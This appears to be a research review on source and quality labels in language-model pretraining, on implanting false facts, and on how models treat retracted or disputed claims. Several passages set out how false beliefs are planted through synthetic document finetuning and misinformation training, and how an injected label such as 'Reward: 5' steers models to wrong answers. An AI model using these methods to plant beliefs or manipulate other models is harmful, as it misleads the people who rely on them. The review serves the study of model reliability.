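Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, a model of 1.63 billion parameters, with a "control code" at the start of each stretch of text. The code named the source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum, and users could choose a code to get text of that kind. For one collection of web pages, the researchers put each page's full web address before its text.

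The model could then respond to addresses that didn't exist. The researchers made up CNN addresses for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained the year 2007, and about Trump and May when it contained 2018. (The first address gave the date as September 2007, by which time Gordon Brown had replaced Blair. The label produced a plausible story for the year, not an accurate one.)

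Keskar and colleagues also ran the model in reverse, to estimate which source a sentence was most likely to come from:

```
p(source | text) is proportional to p(text | source) × p(source)
```

For "Global warming is a lie.", the top three sources were Reddit forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. When the full stop was removed, a forum that explains things in simple terms replaced the conspiracy forum. Keskar and colleagues warned that this method doesn't measure whether a statement is true, since competing claims often appear in the same places.

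Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled text by quality instead of source. In one experiment, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" token before acceptable sentences and a "bad" token before the rest. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Text generated after the "good" token had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model trained without labels. Although the labelled model had still learned from the toxic sentences, it mostly didn't imitate them.

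Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked substantially better before each sentence or line of code than before whole documents. The result is encouraging for inline tags, which also apply to single statements. A developer could match this arrangement by moving [citation needed] from the end of a sentence to the beginning.

The researchers compared labels with several other methods. One of them, called unlikelihood training, replaces the usual loss on the words of a bad sentence with:

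```
−log(1 − p(word | earlier words))
```

This loss makes the words less probable, which neither a label nor a tag does. But if it were applied to a disputed sentence, it would also lower the probability of words nobody disputes, such as "Japan" and "August" in the kendo example. Across three tasks (avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information and writing tidy Python code), labels most consistently balanced reducing unwanted text with keeping the model's general ability.

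Korbak and colleagues listed falsehoods among the kinds of text they wanted models to avoid, but none of their three tasks tested for falsehoods. Toxicity is also easier to label automatically than the status of a claim, because toxicity is mostly visible in the wording, while a claim's status depends on sources outside the sentence.

Labels may also affect how well a model stores facts. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on synthetic biographies mixed with unrelated text. With seven parts junk to one part useful text, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, according to a summary in *It's All Training* (2026). Putting a special token before each biography improved the models' memory for the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that website names might work the same way in real web text.

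### MeCo: web addresses in pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested this idea at a realistic scale. Their method, MeCo, has two phases:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the name of its website, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covers only the document's own words.
2. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels, so that the model also learns to work without them.

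The second phase is essential. A model trained only on labelled documents averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when the researchers tested it without labels, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels. A model trained in both phases averaged 56.7.

The main experiment used 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on DCLM, a heavily filtered web corpus. The table shows the averages and the scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

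| Training | Tokens | Average of ten benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, on better-rated documents | Selected from 250 billion | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Standard, with more data | 240 billion | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 | 38.5 |

MeCo therefore matched a standard model that had trained on 50% more data. The gain was uneven, with scores rising by 5.2 points on a set of elementary science questions but falling on three of the ten benchmarks, including two tests of common sense.

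MeCo improved the score on TruthfulQA, the benchmark closest to the problem of doubtful claims, by 3.3 points. But training on better-rated documents or more data raised the score by 2.6 points without any labels, so most of MeCo's improvement may come from the model being better in general.

Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used 1,000 questions per benchmark. Sampling error alone would be about half a point on a ten-benchmark average, although it matters less when two models answer the same questions. The stronger evidence for a real effect is that MeCo consistently improved the average, both for models of 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and for models trained on C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM.

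The researchers also put an invented web address suited to each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com, before the test questions. This raised MeCo's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 but hardly changed the standard model's. The choice of address had a larger effect when the model got no worked examples. On common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with that of the trivia site Fact Monster.

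The model had the same facts available in all three cases, so an address can affect which of them it uses. The model may simply have associated a trivia site with questions that have short, correct answers. Putting en.wikipedia.org first also made its text several times less toxic than the standard model's text without an address. Neither test shows whether the model could distinguish statements that had a source from those that didn't.

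To find out what the model was learning from the addresses, Gao and colleagues replaced them with other labels:

| Label before each document | Example | Average of ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the website | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Ending only | org | 56.2 |
| Random string for each website | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

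The random strings did as well as the real names, even though "7dsjuj3a-olp0" doesn't indicate that a page comes from an encyclopedia. The labels seem to work because documents from the same site share one. The model may learn which groups are most useful, or it may organise what it learns by group. The researchers couldn't determine which.

This fits the experiments on implicit meta-learning, in which random tags also affected how a model used the text after them. A status label could therefore work even if the model didn't understand the words "citation needed" at first. But the random strings group pages by website, while the tag would group sentences about kendo, chemistry and minor politicians that have little in common except that an editor asked for a source.

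### Which labels save data

In May 2025, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared several kinds of label under the same conditions in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Throughout training, they labelled 90% of the text and left the other 10% unlabelled, instead of using a separate final phase.

Full web addresses again reduced the amount of training data needed. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion without labels. FineWeb-Edu's ratings of educational value, used as quality scores, brought no reduction, nor did labels for topic and format.

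Addresses helped only when the test prompt contained five worked examples, raising the average over nine benchmarks from 46.7 to 47.8. Without examples, the average went from 46.7 to 46.9, a difference too small to mean much. Adding a quality score to the address lowered the five-example average to 46.1, below that of the model with no labels.

Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's two phases and got no improvement over the standard model. They suggest that differences in data, models and testing software could explain this. Gao and colleagues did slightly better with two phases than with a constant mixture, so the two teams' results also conflict on the schedule. Both teams found that addresses help, but the best way to use them is unsettled.

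In *Beyond URLs*, which also tested labels after the text, Fan and colleagues revised part of the earlier conclusion. The quality scores in the first study had only three values, 3 to 5. With the unrounded scores, which ranged from about 25 to 50, quality labels saved as much data as addresses did.

| Label before the text | Average of nine benchmarks | Tokens needed to match 100 billion without labels |
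| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7 | 100 billion |
| Full address | 47.7 | 60 billion |
| Quality score, three values | 46.6 | No saving |
| Quality score, detailed | 47.3 | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | No saving |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 80 billion |

A label for claim status would probably look more like the three-value score than the detailed one, because Wikipedia's main tags divide statements into only a handful of groups and nearly all statements have no tag. If only detailed labels help, a status label in front of the text may do little for general performance. Wikimedia's numerical scores for reference need could provide more detail, but only for whole articles.

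The best labels placed before the text reduced the data needed by about 40%, twice as much as the best labels placed after it. The detailed quality score worked better than the three-value score before the text, but only the three-value score helped after it. The researchers suspect that, in that position, training focused too heavily on predicting the exact detailed score. A simple tag that follows the text, as such tags usually do, is therefore not necessarily at a disadvantage because it is simple.

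Part of the benefit of an address may come from identifying the page's subject. For example, the address of the Wikipedia article on kendo ends in "Kendo", which makes the article's first words much easier to predict. The full address gave an average of 47.7, compared with 47.2 for the site name alone and 46.9 for the page name alone, so the two parts seem to help in different ways. Neither part indicates which sentences on the page lack a source.

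Labels that save no data can still steer a model's writing. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the researchers strengthened the effect of a label with this formula, applied to the scores that the model converts into word probabilities:

```
score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)
```

With γ = 1, the label has its normal effect, and a higher γ exaggerates it. On health questions, a health label with γ = 1.5 raised GPT-4o's average rating of the answers from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10. With a fashion blog label and γ = 4, a model completing a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated wrote that "he wore too much jewelry". The label made the text more like a fashion blog but less accurate. A label such as "well sourced" could similarly lead a model to write in the style of a well-sourced article, with footnotes, without having any sources.

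### Why labels can hurt on short prompts

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, investigated why labels help on some tasks and not on others. Real web text is too complicated for this, so they used artificial grammars, in which they knew exactly what each label meant.

A program generated each sentence from a single symbol by replacing every symbol with two or three others, in five rounds. Each round used one of two sets of rules, so there were 32 (2^5) possible grammars. The labels showed which set was used in the first round, the first three rounds or all five. Half of the training sentences had these labels, and the rest had blanks in the same positions.

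The researchers then tested the models without labels. They gave each one the first few symbols of a sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

| Rounds described by the labels in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
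| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when given only five symbols. When given 25 or more, the models trained with labels for one or three rounds did better than the model trained with no labels, but labels for all five rounds helped little or not at all.

The formula with Wikipedia and Reddit explains the pattern. To continue an unlabelled text, a model has to work out which grammar (or source) the text comes from and predict the next word for that grammar. Each unlabelled sentence in training trains both skills, but a labelled one trains mainly the second, because the label already identifies the grammar. A model trained with labels therefore has trouble recognising the grammar from a few symbols, although a longer text gives it enough clues.

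Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by training simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. Near the start of a sentence, the classifiers did about as well as guessing for models trained with three or five labels, and much better for the model trained with none. After 50 to 100 symbols, most of the difference had disappeared. All the models had practically the same average loss when tested without labels, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the problem.

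The same explanation fits the result that addresses helped only with five worked examples in the prompt. It also suggests that a model that always gets the label "disputed" before disputed sentences could be less likely to learn the other signs of a disputed claim. A user's question about when the term "kendo" was coined is short and has no label. A longer prompt would help only if it contained clues about the claim's status.

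Artificial grammars are much simpler than natural language, and real models learn from far more varied text, so they are unlikely to show the same near-total failure as the models in the table. Labeling less of the text might also reduce the problem, but it still occurred in this experiment, where half of the sentences had no labels.

### From documents to claims

Apart from the good and bad markers of Korbak and colleagues, these labels mostly describe whole documents. A sentence with three footnotes and a sentence marked [dubious] both get the label en.wikipedia.org. If another site copies the kendo article, the copy gets a different address but contains the same unsupported date.

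Labels on single claims would give the model very little information on average, because so few claims have a tag. Suppose a developer put either "citation needed" or "no tag" before every sentence, and three sentences in a thousand had the first label. The average information in a label would be:

```
−0.003 log2 0.003 − 0.997 log2 0.997 = about 0.03 bits
```

Knowing the label can reduce the average loss on a sentence by at most this much. For a 25-token sentence like the one in the earlier base-rate example, the reduction would be at most one part in 2,400. A model may still learn such a distinction, but benchmark averages would be a poor way to detect it.

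Some developers still labeled whole documents in 2026. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose training texts begin with their content type, language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026) puts the web address, country and continent before news articles. Its experiments distinguish labels present in training from those present when someone uses the model. The same design would suit a test of status labels.

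Castillo and colleagues go further by labelling segments of a document, each a few paragraphs long at most. Software automatically detects which of 844 features of content and style each segment has, and these become its labels. The model receives the labels through a separate channel and also learns to predict the features of the next segment. In principle, this prediction task trains the skill that Higuchi and colleagues found lacking. The segments are still longer than most claims, and a feature detected in the text itself can't show whether a source exists.

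*It's All Training* comes closer to labelling claims. The researchers used language models to turn about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. Symbols in the reasoning mark individual points as certain or uncertain. The reasoning comes before the answer, so these symbols can influence every word of the answer. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because otherwise the model would learn that every question has a confident answer.

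To test the symbols, the researchers asked four models about Wikipedia subjects and divided the answers by whether certain or uncertain marks were more common in the reasoning. They then checked what share of the facts in each answer the Wikipedia article supported:

| Model size (parameters) | Mostly certain marks | Mostly uncertain marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| About 350 million | 35% | 25% |
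| About 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion (1 billion active at a time) | 50% | 41% |

The three larger models also stated about 15% to 20% fewer facts when uncertain marks were more common. So a model can learn to use marks of certainty that partly match its accuracy, though the differences are modest and the test covers whole answers, not individual claims. Retraining the 600-million-parameter model without the reasoning lowered its TruthfulQA score by 9.1 points, but this removed the rest of the reasoning as well as the marks.

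These marks also differ from Wikipedia's tags because a language model wrote them to express how certain a point was, while [citation needed] records an editor's view that a statement should have a source. A model could be certain of the kendo date because it appeared hundreds of times in the training data, even if every copy came from the same unsourced sentence.

A model trained with reliable labels can also learn to follow them instead of the evidence. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, finetuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. A nonsense word, "Florp", worked as well as "Reward", and telling the models to ignore the note made almost no difference. Without notes, the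 models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

If a developer trained a model on text where "well sourced" always came with a correct claim, anyone could make a false claim more convincing to the model by adding those words. The risk depends on how reliable the label was in training. In another experiment, Jia and Wu found that a model followed a misplaced note 95% of the time if the note had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if it had been right for half of the questions. Wikipedia's tags often mark true statements and miss many false ones, so they are probably too unreliable to produce such strong dependence. Cleaner labels that a developer creates specially for training carry a greater risk.

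## Training on text marked as false or retracted, 2025 to 2026

Jia and Wu's models learned to follow a note that always appeared beside the right answer. A [dubious] tag instead marks the claim beside it as possibly wrong. Evidence on similar cases comes from models finetuned on false documents with a warning at the top, and from papers that were probably already in many models' training data when journals retracted them.

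### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied synthetic document finetuning, a technique for making a finished chat model accept a false claim. Safety researchers use it to build models with known false beliefs for testing. It has three steps:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
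2. A language model writes 40,000 documents that fit the description, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then revises them. Each is about 500 tokens long.
3. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4 and finetune the chat model to predict all of this text.

The last step rewards next-word prediction, as pretraining does, but on a very unusual mixture. About 20 million tokens all support a single claim.

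Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers sorted 24 false facts into four groups by how plausible the model should find them.

| Group | Example of an implanted claim |
| --- | --- |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the end of the model's training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
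| Events after the end of the model's training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |

Slocum and colleagues say that a model "believes" a fact if it treats the fact like something it learned in pretraining. A direct question can't establish this, so they added harder tests. After implanting the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They told the model it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they trained linear classifiers on the model's internal activations for ordinary true and false statements, then used them to classify the implanted claim as true or false.

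Except for the egregious claims, the models used most of the implanted claims in new tasks and defended them in debate, and the classifiers grouped them with true statements. A stricter classifier, trained partly on other implanted facts, still identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. When the researchers put the false claim in the prompt instead of the training data, the model used it but often gave it up under pressure.

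Belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens.

### Warnings at the top of the document

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the technique would fail on a model that could tell the documents were false by repeating the training with increasingly obvious warnings. The shortest warning described the text as a synthetic document "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false".

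| What the researchers added | Kind of training text | Effect on belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The short warning | Documents | Weaker for egregious facts, little or no change for the rest |
| The short warning, a summary of the false story and a list of its false parts | Documents | The same |
| A statement that the document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Documents | The same |
| A warning before the user's question or before the answer | Chats | The same |
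| The false story and an instruction to pretend it is true | Documents | None for egregious facts; much weaker for the rest on one of the harder tests |
| The false story and an instruction to pretend it is true | Chats | None for any group |

The bar charts of these results don't give exact percentages, but they show fairly clearly that warnings helped only where the model already had strong reasons to reject the claim.

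When Slocum and colleagues showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it found the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. The researchers offer two explanations, but their experiments don't decide between them. The model may not apply this ability during training, or it may detect that the text is false and learn the claim anyway.

A third possibility is that the warning added little information. The original Llama model rated many of the unmarked documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as the marked ones, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the technique before applying the technique to that model, and this made no difference either. Belief in the implanted facts stayed level or rose with model size, across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

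The warning came before the claim, whereas most inline tags come after it, but the belief still carried over to questions without a warning.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend worked in chats because it put the model into a role, and training then changed how the model played that role instead of how it answers normally. They removed the instruction before testing. Copying is a simpler mechanism that may have contributed. The instruction contained the whole false story, so the model could predict the false answers by copying from it and had less to learn from training. Copying can't be the full explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the story and had no such effect.

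Apparent credibility also mattered little. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the claims came from famous institutions, invented ones or no named source, and the model believed them to the same degree. Their result seems to differ from those of the implicit meta-learning experiments because their training lacked an earlier stage that showed the model which tag to rely on. A model may ignore signs of reliability until another part of its training makes them useful.

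The kendo date resembles their plausible facts more than their egregious ones. Nothing about 1919 is absurd, and few other texts are likely to contradict it. If the result carries over, a [dubious] tag would have the least effect on this kind of claim, where nothing else indicates that the claim is false.

### From finetuning to pretraining

An inline Wikipedia tag should have less effect than the warnings in these documents, for two reasons. Slocum and colleagues put a warning on every document, whereas most copies of a tagged claim on the web have no tag. They also stated outright that the contents were false, which is stronger than [dubious] and much stronger than [citation needed]. However, 40,000 documents supporting one claim may overwhelm a warning that would have mattered if the model had seen the claim only a few times.

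Many claims tagged [citation needed] are true, so weaker belief in them isn't the right goal. A model that learned the tag well would give a tagged date, such as 1919, and state that the article had no source for it. The experiments with warnings measured whether the model accepted the claim, not whether it could later report that the text had come with a warning.

The use of a finished chat model is a further difference. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that this kind of finetuning damages a chat model's sense of what is real. Their documents described invented AI behaviours and mentioned invented companies and people. After training on them, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, also became more credulous about things the documents never mentioned. The researchers asked whether each name was real or fictional and measured the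 probability of "real":

| Model | Harry Potter | Tyrell Corporation (from the film *Blade Runner*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before finetuning | 1% | 3% |
| Finetuned as a chat model | 55% | 53% |
| Finetuned before chat training, then combined | 25% | 18% |

For the last row, Nutter and colleagues finetuned the base model, which had only been through pretraining, and added the resulting parameter changes to the chat model. This imitates training on the documents at an earlier stage. Acceptance of the invented things that the documents described was similar either way, at 95% for the chat model and 98% for the combined one. Experiments on chat models therefore probably exaggerate the general confusion, but not the acceptance of the repeated claim.

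Nutter and colleagues also tried putting a fixed, meaningless marker before every document and excluding it from the loss. In one chat model, this cut average belief in well-known fictional things from 52% to 26%, and in made-up ones from 59% to 28%. It also weakened the intended behaviour by about 13 points on average. Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe already included such a marker, because without it the model kept mentioning the implanted fact in unrelated answers. Their marker reduced these mentions with little effect on belief. A label in front of a text may therefore influence when a model mentions a claim more than whether it believes the claim.

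A model can learn to apply a label to new claims if it is trained on enough examples. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, finetuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about false facts, each preceded by a "facts" tag that stated the fact. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the model acted on it without mentioning the tag 9% of the time before finetuning, 65% after finetuning on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

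Sutradhar and Roger's tag has the opposite purpose to [dubious], since it teaches the model to accept whatever is inside. But they mixed in documents with true facts so that the tag wouldn't become a signal that false text follows, a precaution that makes sense only if a model could learn such a signal. Wikipedia has more than enough tagged claims to supply the examples, but it lacks consistency. The tag in Sutradhar and Roger's data always matched the document after it, while an inline tag rarely changes anything in the text that follows.

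This training also instilled the false fact less firmly than finetuning on that fact alone. The model abandoned it more often when a user pushed back or asked a question that assumed the true fact.

### False answers and the decisions based on them

The results of all these experiments depend on how the researchers measure belief. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show how far two reasonable measures can diverge. They continued training eight models on text that included 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same text with the true capitals.

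The direct test compared the probabilities the model gave to the true and false capitals as the ending of a simple sentence. The indirect test was a game that did not appear in training, with eight city cards that included both capitals. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital was one of four listed cities. A fixed rule then chose the card that best fitted the answers. The table gives the results for four of the models.

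| Model | Preferred the false capital when asked directly | Game chose the false capital, after true statements | Game chose the false capital, after false statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

On the direct test, all eight models gave the false capitals 95.8% to 100% of the time, but training on the false capitals raised the share of false choices in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Someone who relied on the direct test alone would conclude that the models had fully accepted the false capitals.

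Part of the gap comes from the game's design. The two capitals differ on four of the seven questions, and the rule normally picks the false capital only if at least three of those four answers point to it, so the rule corrects occasional errors. But the gap also appears in single answers. On one question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false one 42% of the time after false training, compared with 27% to 29% after true training.

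The rate at which the model chooses the false capital also understates the damage. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, more than twice as much as its false choices rose. When some answers are based on Paris and others on Berlin, the rule can lead to a third city.

These results are compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models did use implanted facts in later tasks. Tian and Rizoiu trained on short statements from templates, while Slocum and colleagues used thousands of varied documents and found that the variety hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. A claim copied word for word from Wikipedia to many other sites is closer to the templates, so a model might recite the kendo date when asked but make little use of it elsewhere.

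Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation, using Facebook posts that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action, 24 of them on charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained one set of models on the posts, another on corrected versions and a third on unrelated text. When asked for summaries and briefings about the fires, the first set asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, the second in 3 and the third in 1.

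Correcting the wording therefore prevented most of the false assertions. An inline tag leaves the claim's wording unchanged, and a further experiment suggests that this wording matters. When passages gave the correct number, 24, but used the phrase "arrests for arson", 58% of answers still falsely asserted arrests. No answers did so when the passages gave the wrong number but described charges instead of arrests. The models could learn the story and the number separately, and only 7 of the 15 false assertions in the first experiment included the figure 183.

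A later correction doesn't necessarily undo the effect. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on false capitals in place of the true ones, then trained it further on the true ones. The model then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A control model that had the same extra training but had never been trained on the false statements scored 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared beside true ones, as conflicting copies do on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. These comparisons cover three runs of one type of model, so they show that a lasting effect is possible but don't establish how common it is.

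### Retracted papers

Retraction notices are the closest natural example of text marked as false, because models' pretraining data included them. A journal retracts a paper when it finds serious error, misconduct or another problem, and it may put "RETRACTED:" before the title. A retraction is a stronger judgement than any inline tag, and it applies to the whole paper.

For *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini 30 times to assess the quality of each of 217 widely discussed articles that were retracted or otherwise in doubt. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Retraction Watch reported in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* that ChatGPT also presented some retracted findings as true.

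A question about an article's quality might not bring out what a model has learned about its retraction, so Thelwall (2026) asked about retraction directly in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*. He gave three open models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models' training data ran to mid-2024 or later, so it could have covered the retractions. GPT OSS 120B's answers described 82% of the articles as not retracted, compared with 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1.

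The models had still learned something about the retractions, however. They identified 12% to 18% of the retracted articles, while only about 0.1% of their usable answers about the full texts of other articles wrongly reported a retraction. All three recognised the same 14 retracted articles, whereas an average of about 0.5 would be expected if their answers were independent. But their explanations were usually wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated and irreproducible data, which doesn't match the journal's notice.

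The models did much better when the notice was in the text they were given. Three articles in the comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models detected it in eight of nine cases when given the full text. Slocum and colleagues found the same contrast with their disclaimers, which the model recognised when they were in its prompt but which had little effect in training.

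The wording of the prompt may explain part of the failure. Thelwall told the models to answer about each article "from its title and abstract", and their denials often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in that text. A prompt that asked them to recall any information about the article might have produced more correct answers.

Thelwall says his results don't explain why the models learned so little about retractions. Unmarked copies are probably a large part of the reason. A paper tends to attract most of its attention before it is retracted, and the news stories, blog posts and copied abstracts from that time stay online without a retraction notice.

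Such text changes slowly on Wikipedia. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in English articles. In 336 cases, the article mentioned the retraction when an editor first added the citation. The other 845 were problematic because editors had added them before the retraction, or afterwards without mentioning it. Their status by October 2024 was as follows:

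| What had happened | Citations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editors removed the citation | 464 | 54.9% |
| Editors added a note in the text | 103 | 12.2% |
| No correction visible in the text | 278 | 32.9% |

Most corrections therefore left no label for a model to learn from. Removing a citation doesn't always remove the claim it supported, so some of these claims may remain without a source. Of the 381 problematic citations still in place, 27% had a note. The median time to correction was 3.7 years, and Shi and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the citations were still uncorrected after 1,000 days. A developer who downloaded Wikipedia before a correction got the claim with no warning in the text.

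Data cleaning can remove some existing retraction warnings. Shi and colleagues counted [better source needed] tags as notes in the text, but most conversions from wikitext delete these tags. A sentence saying that the journal retracted the paper would survive. They didn't count the notices that a program called RetractionBot adds to reference lists, because few readers look there. *FineWiki* drops reference sections, so it would lose those notices too. On a journal's own page, "RETRACTED:" is part of the title. C4 keeps only lines that end in punctuation, so it would usually discard the title and keep the abstract. FineWeb would keep the title, but its deduplication could replace the marked page with an unmarked copy.

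The remaining explanation is that the models trained on the notices but couldn't use what they had learned. Thelwall suggests that they may forget the information or store it in a way that the title and abstract don't retrieve. The experiments with disclaimers make this plausible, since every document carried the warning and it had little effect on most claims.

The three models identified many of the same articles as retracted, which is some evidence that the training text matters as well. If each model had missed retractions at random, there would have been less overlap. More likely, those retractions received enough coverage to appear many times in all three sets of training data. A researcher could test this on a model with public training data by counting the marked and unmarked copies of each article and checking whether the model identifies the retractions with the most marked copies.

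## How models treat doubtful claims when reading and answering, 2024 to 2026

Chatbots often answer from web pages and documents in their prompts, so an inline tag could affect an answer even if the model learned nothing about the claim in training. Researchers have tested how models handle contradictory passages, reliability labels and false documents, but apparently nobody has compared a model's answers about the same passage with and without [citation needed].

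### Contradictions that Wikipedia editors tagged

The closest test of how models read doubtful claims is *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024), which uses a different group of tags, three that mark contradictions within one article or between two. The researchers collected about 1,200 articles with these tags and checked 261 of the tags by hand, spending about half an hour on each. They could confirm only 130. This rate is low given that Hsu and colleagues had described such tags as usually justified, though some of the unconfirmed tags may have been left over from problems that editors had already fixed.

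The researchers used the confirmed tags to write 253 questions, each with two passages that give different answers. In one pair, the first passage states that three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and the second states that only two do. About a third of the contradictions require some reasoning to detect. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives the number of people aboard and the number who died. The models apparently didn't get the editors' tags, so they had to detect the conflict without them.

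There were five conditions:

1. The question alone.
2. The question with the first passage.
3. The question with the second passage.
4. The question with both passages.
5. The question with both passages and an instruction to consider conflicting information.

The researchers graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions. In the last two conditions, a correct answer had to include both versions, make clear that they conflicted, and favour neither.

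| Model | Correct with both passages | Correct when also told to consider conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 21% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4% | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6% | 10% |

With only one passage, the same models were right 83% to 98% of the time, so they could understand the text. Given both passages, they usually answered from one and ignored the other. Some gave both answers and then explained why one was wrong. The instruction raised Llama 3's score from 13% to 60% on obvious contradictions and from 6% to 18% on contradictions that required reasoning, though there were only 18 questions of the second kind.

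Asking directly whether the passages contradicted each other seemed to work much better. GPT-4 Turbo found the contradiction and explained it reasonably in about 88% of cases. But when Hou and colleagues edited the passages to agree, the model said they agreed only 44% of the time and invented a conflict in the rest. Similarly, a model that answers "yes" when asked whether a claim lacks a source might be responding more to the question than to the text.

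All of these models are old. *ConflictScore* (June 2026), which introduces a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, still cites the 2024 results as evidence that leading models often ignore conflicts. Nobody appears to have published *WikiContradict* results for the strongest current models, which may well do better.

### Reliability labels on evidence

A prompt can include labels that rate how trustworthy a source is. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models 1,584 claims to check against short pieces of evidence. Each piece came with the name of its source and a label of high, medium, low or unknown trust, and the prompt explained the labels. The model had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and to state its confidence and whether it needed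 more evidence.

The researchers then swapped the high and low labels, kept the evidence and source names the same, and ran the model again. They argue that the verdict should depend only on the evidence, while the labels should affect the model's confidence and its request for more evidence. This rule would suit [citation needed] well, since a missing source is a reason to look for one and be less certain, but not to conclude that the claim is false.

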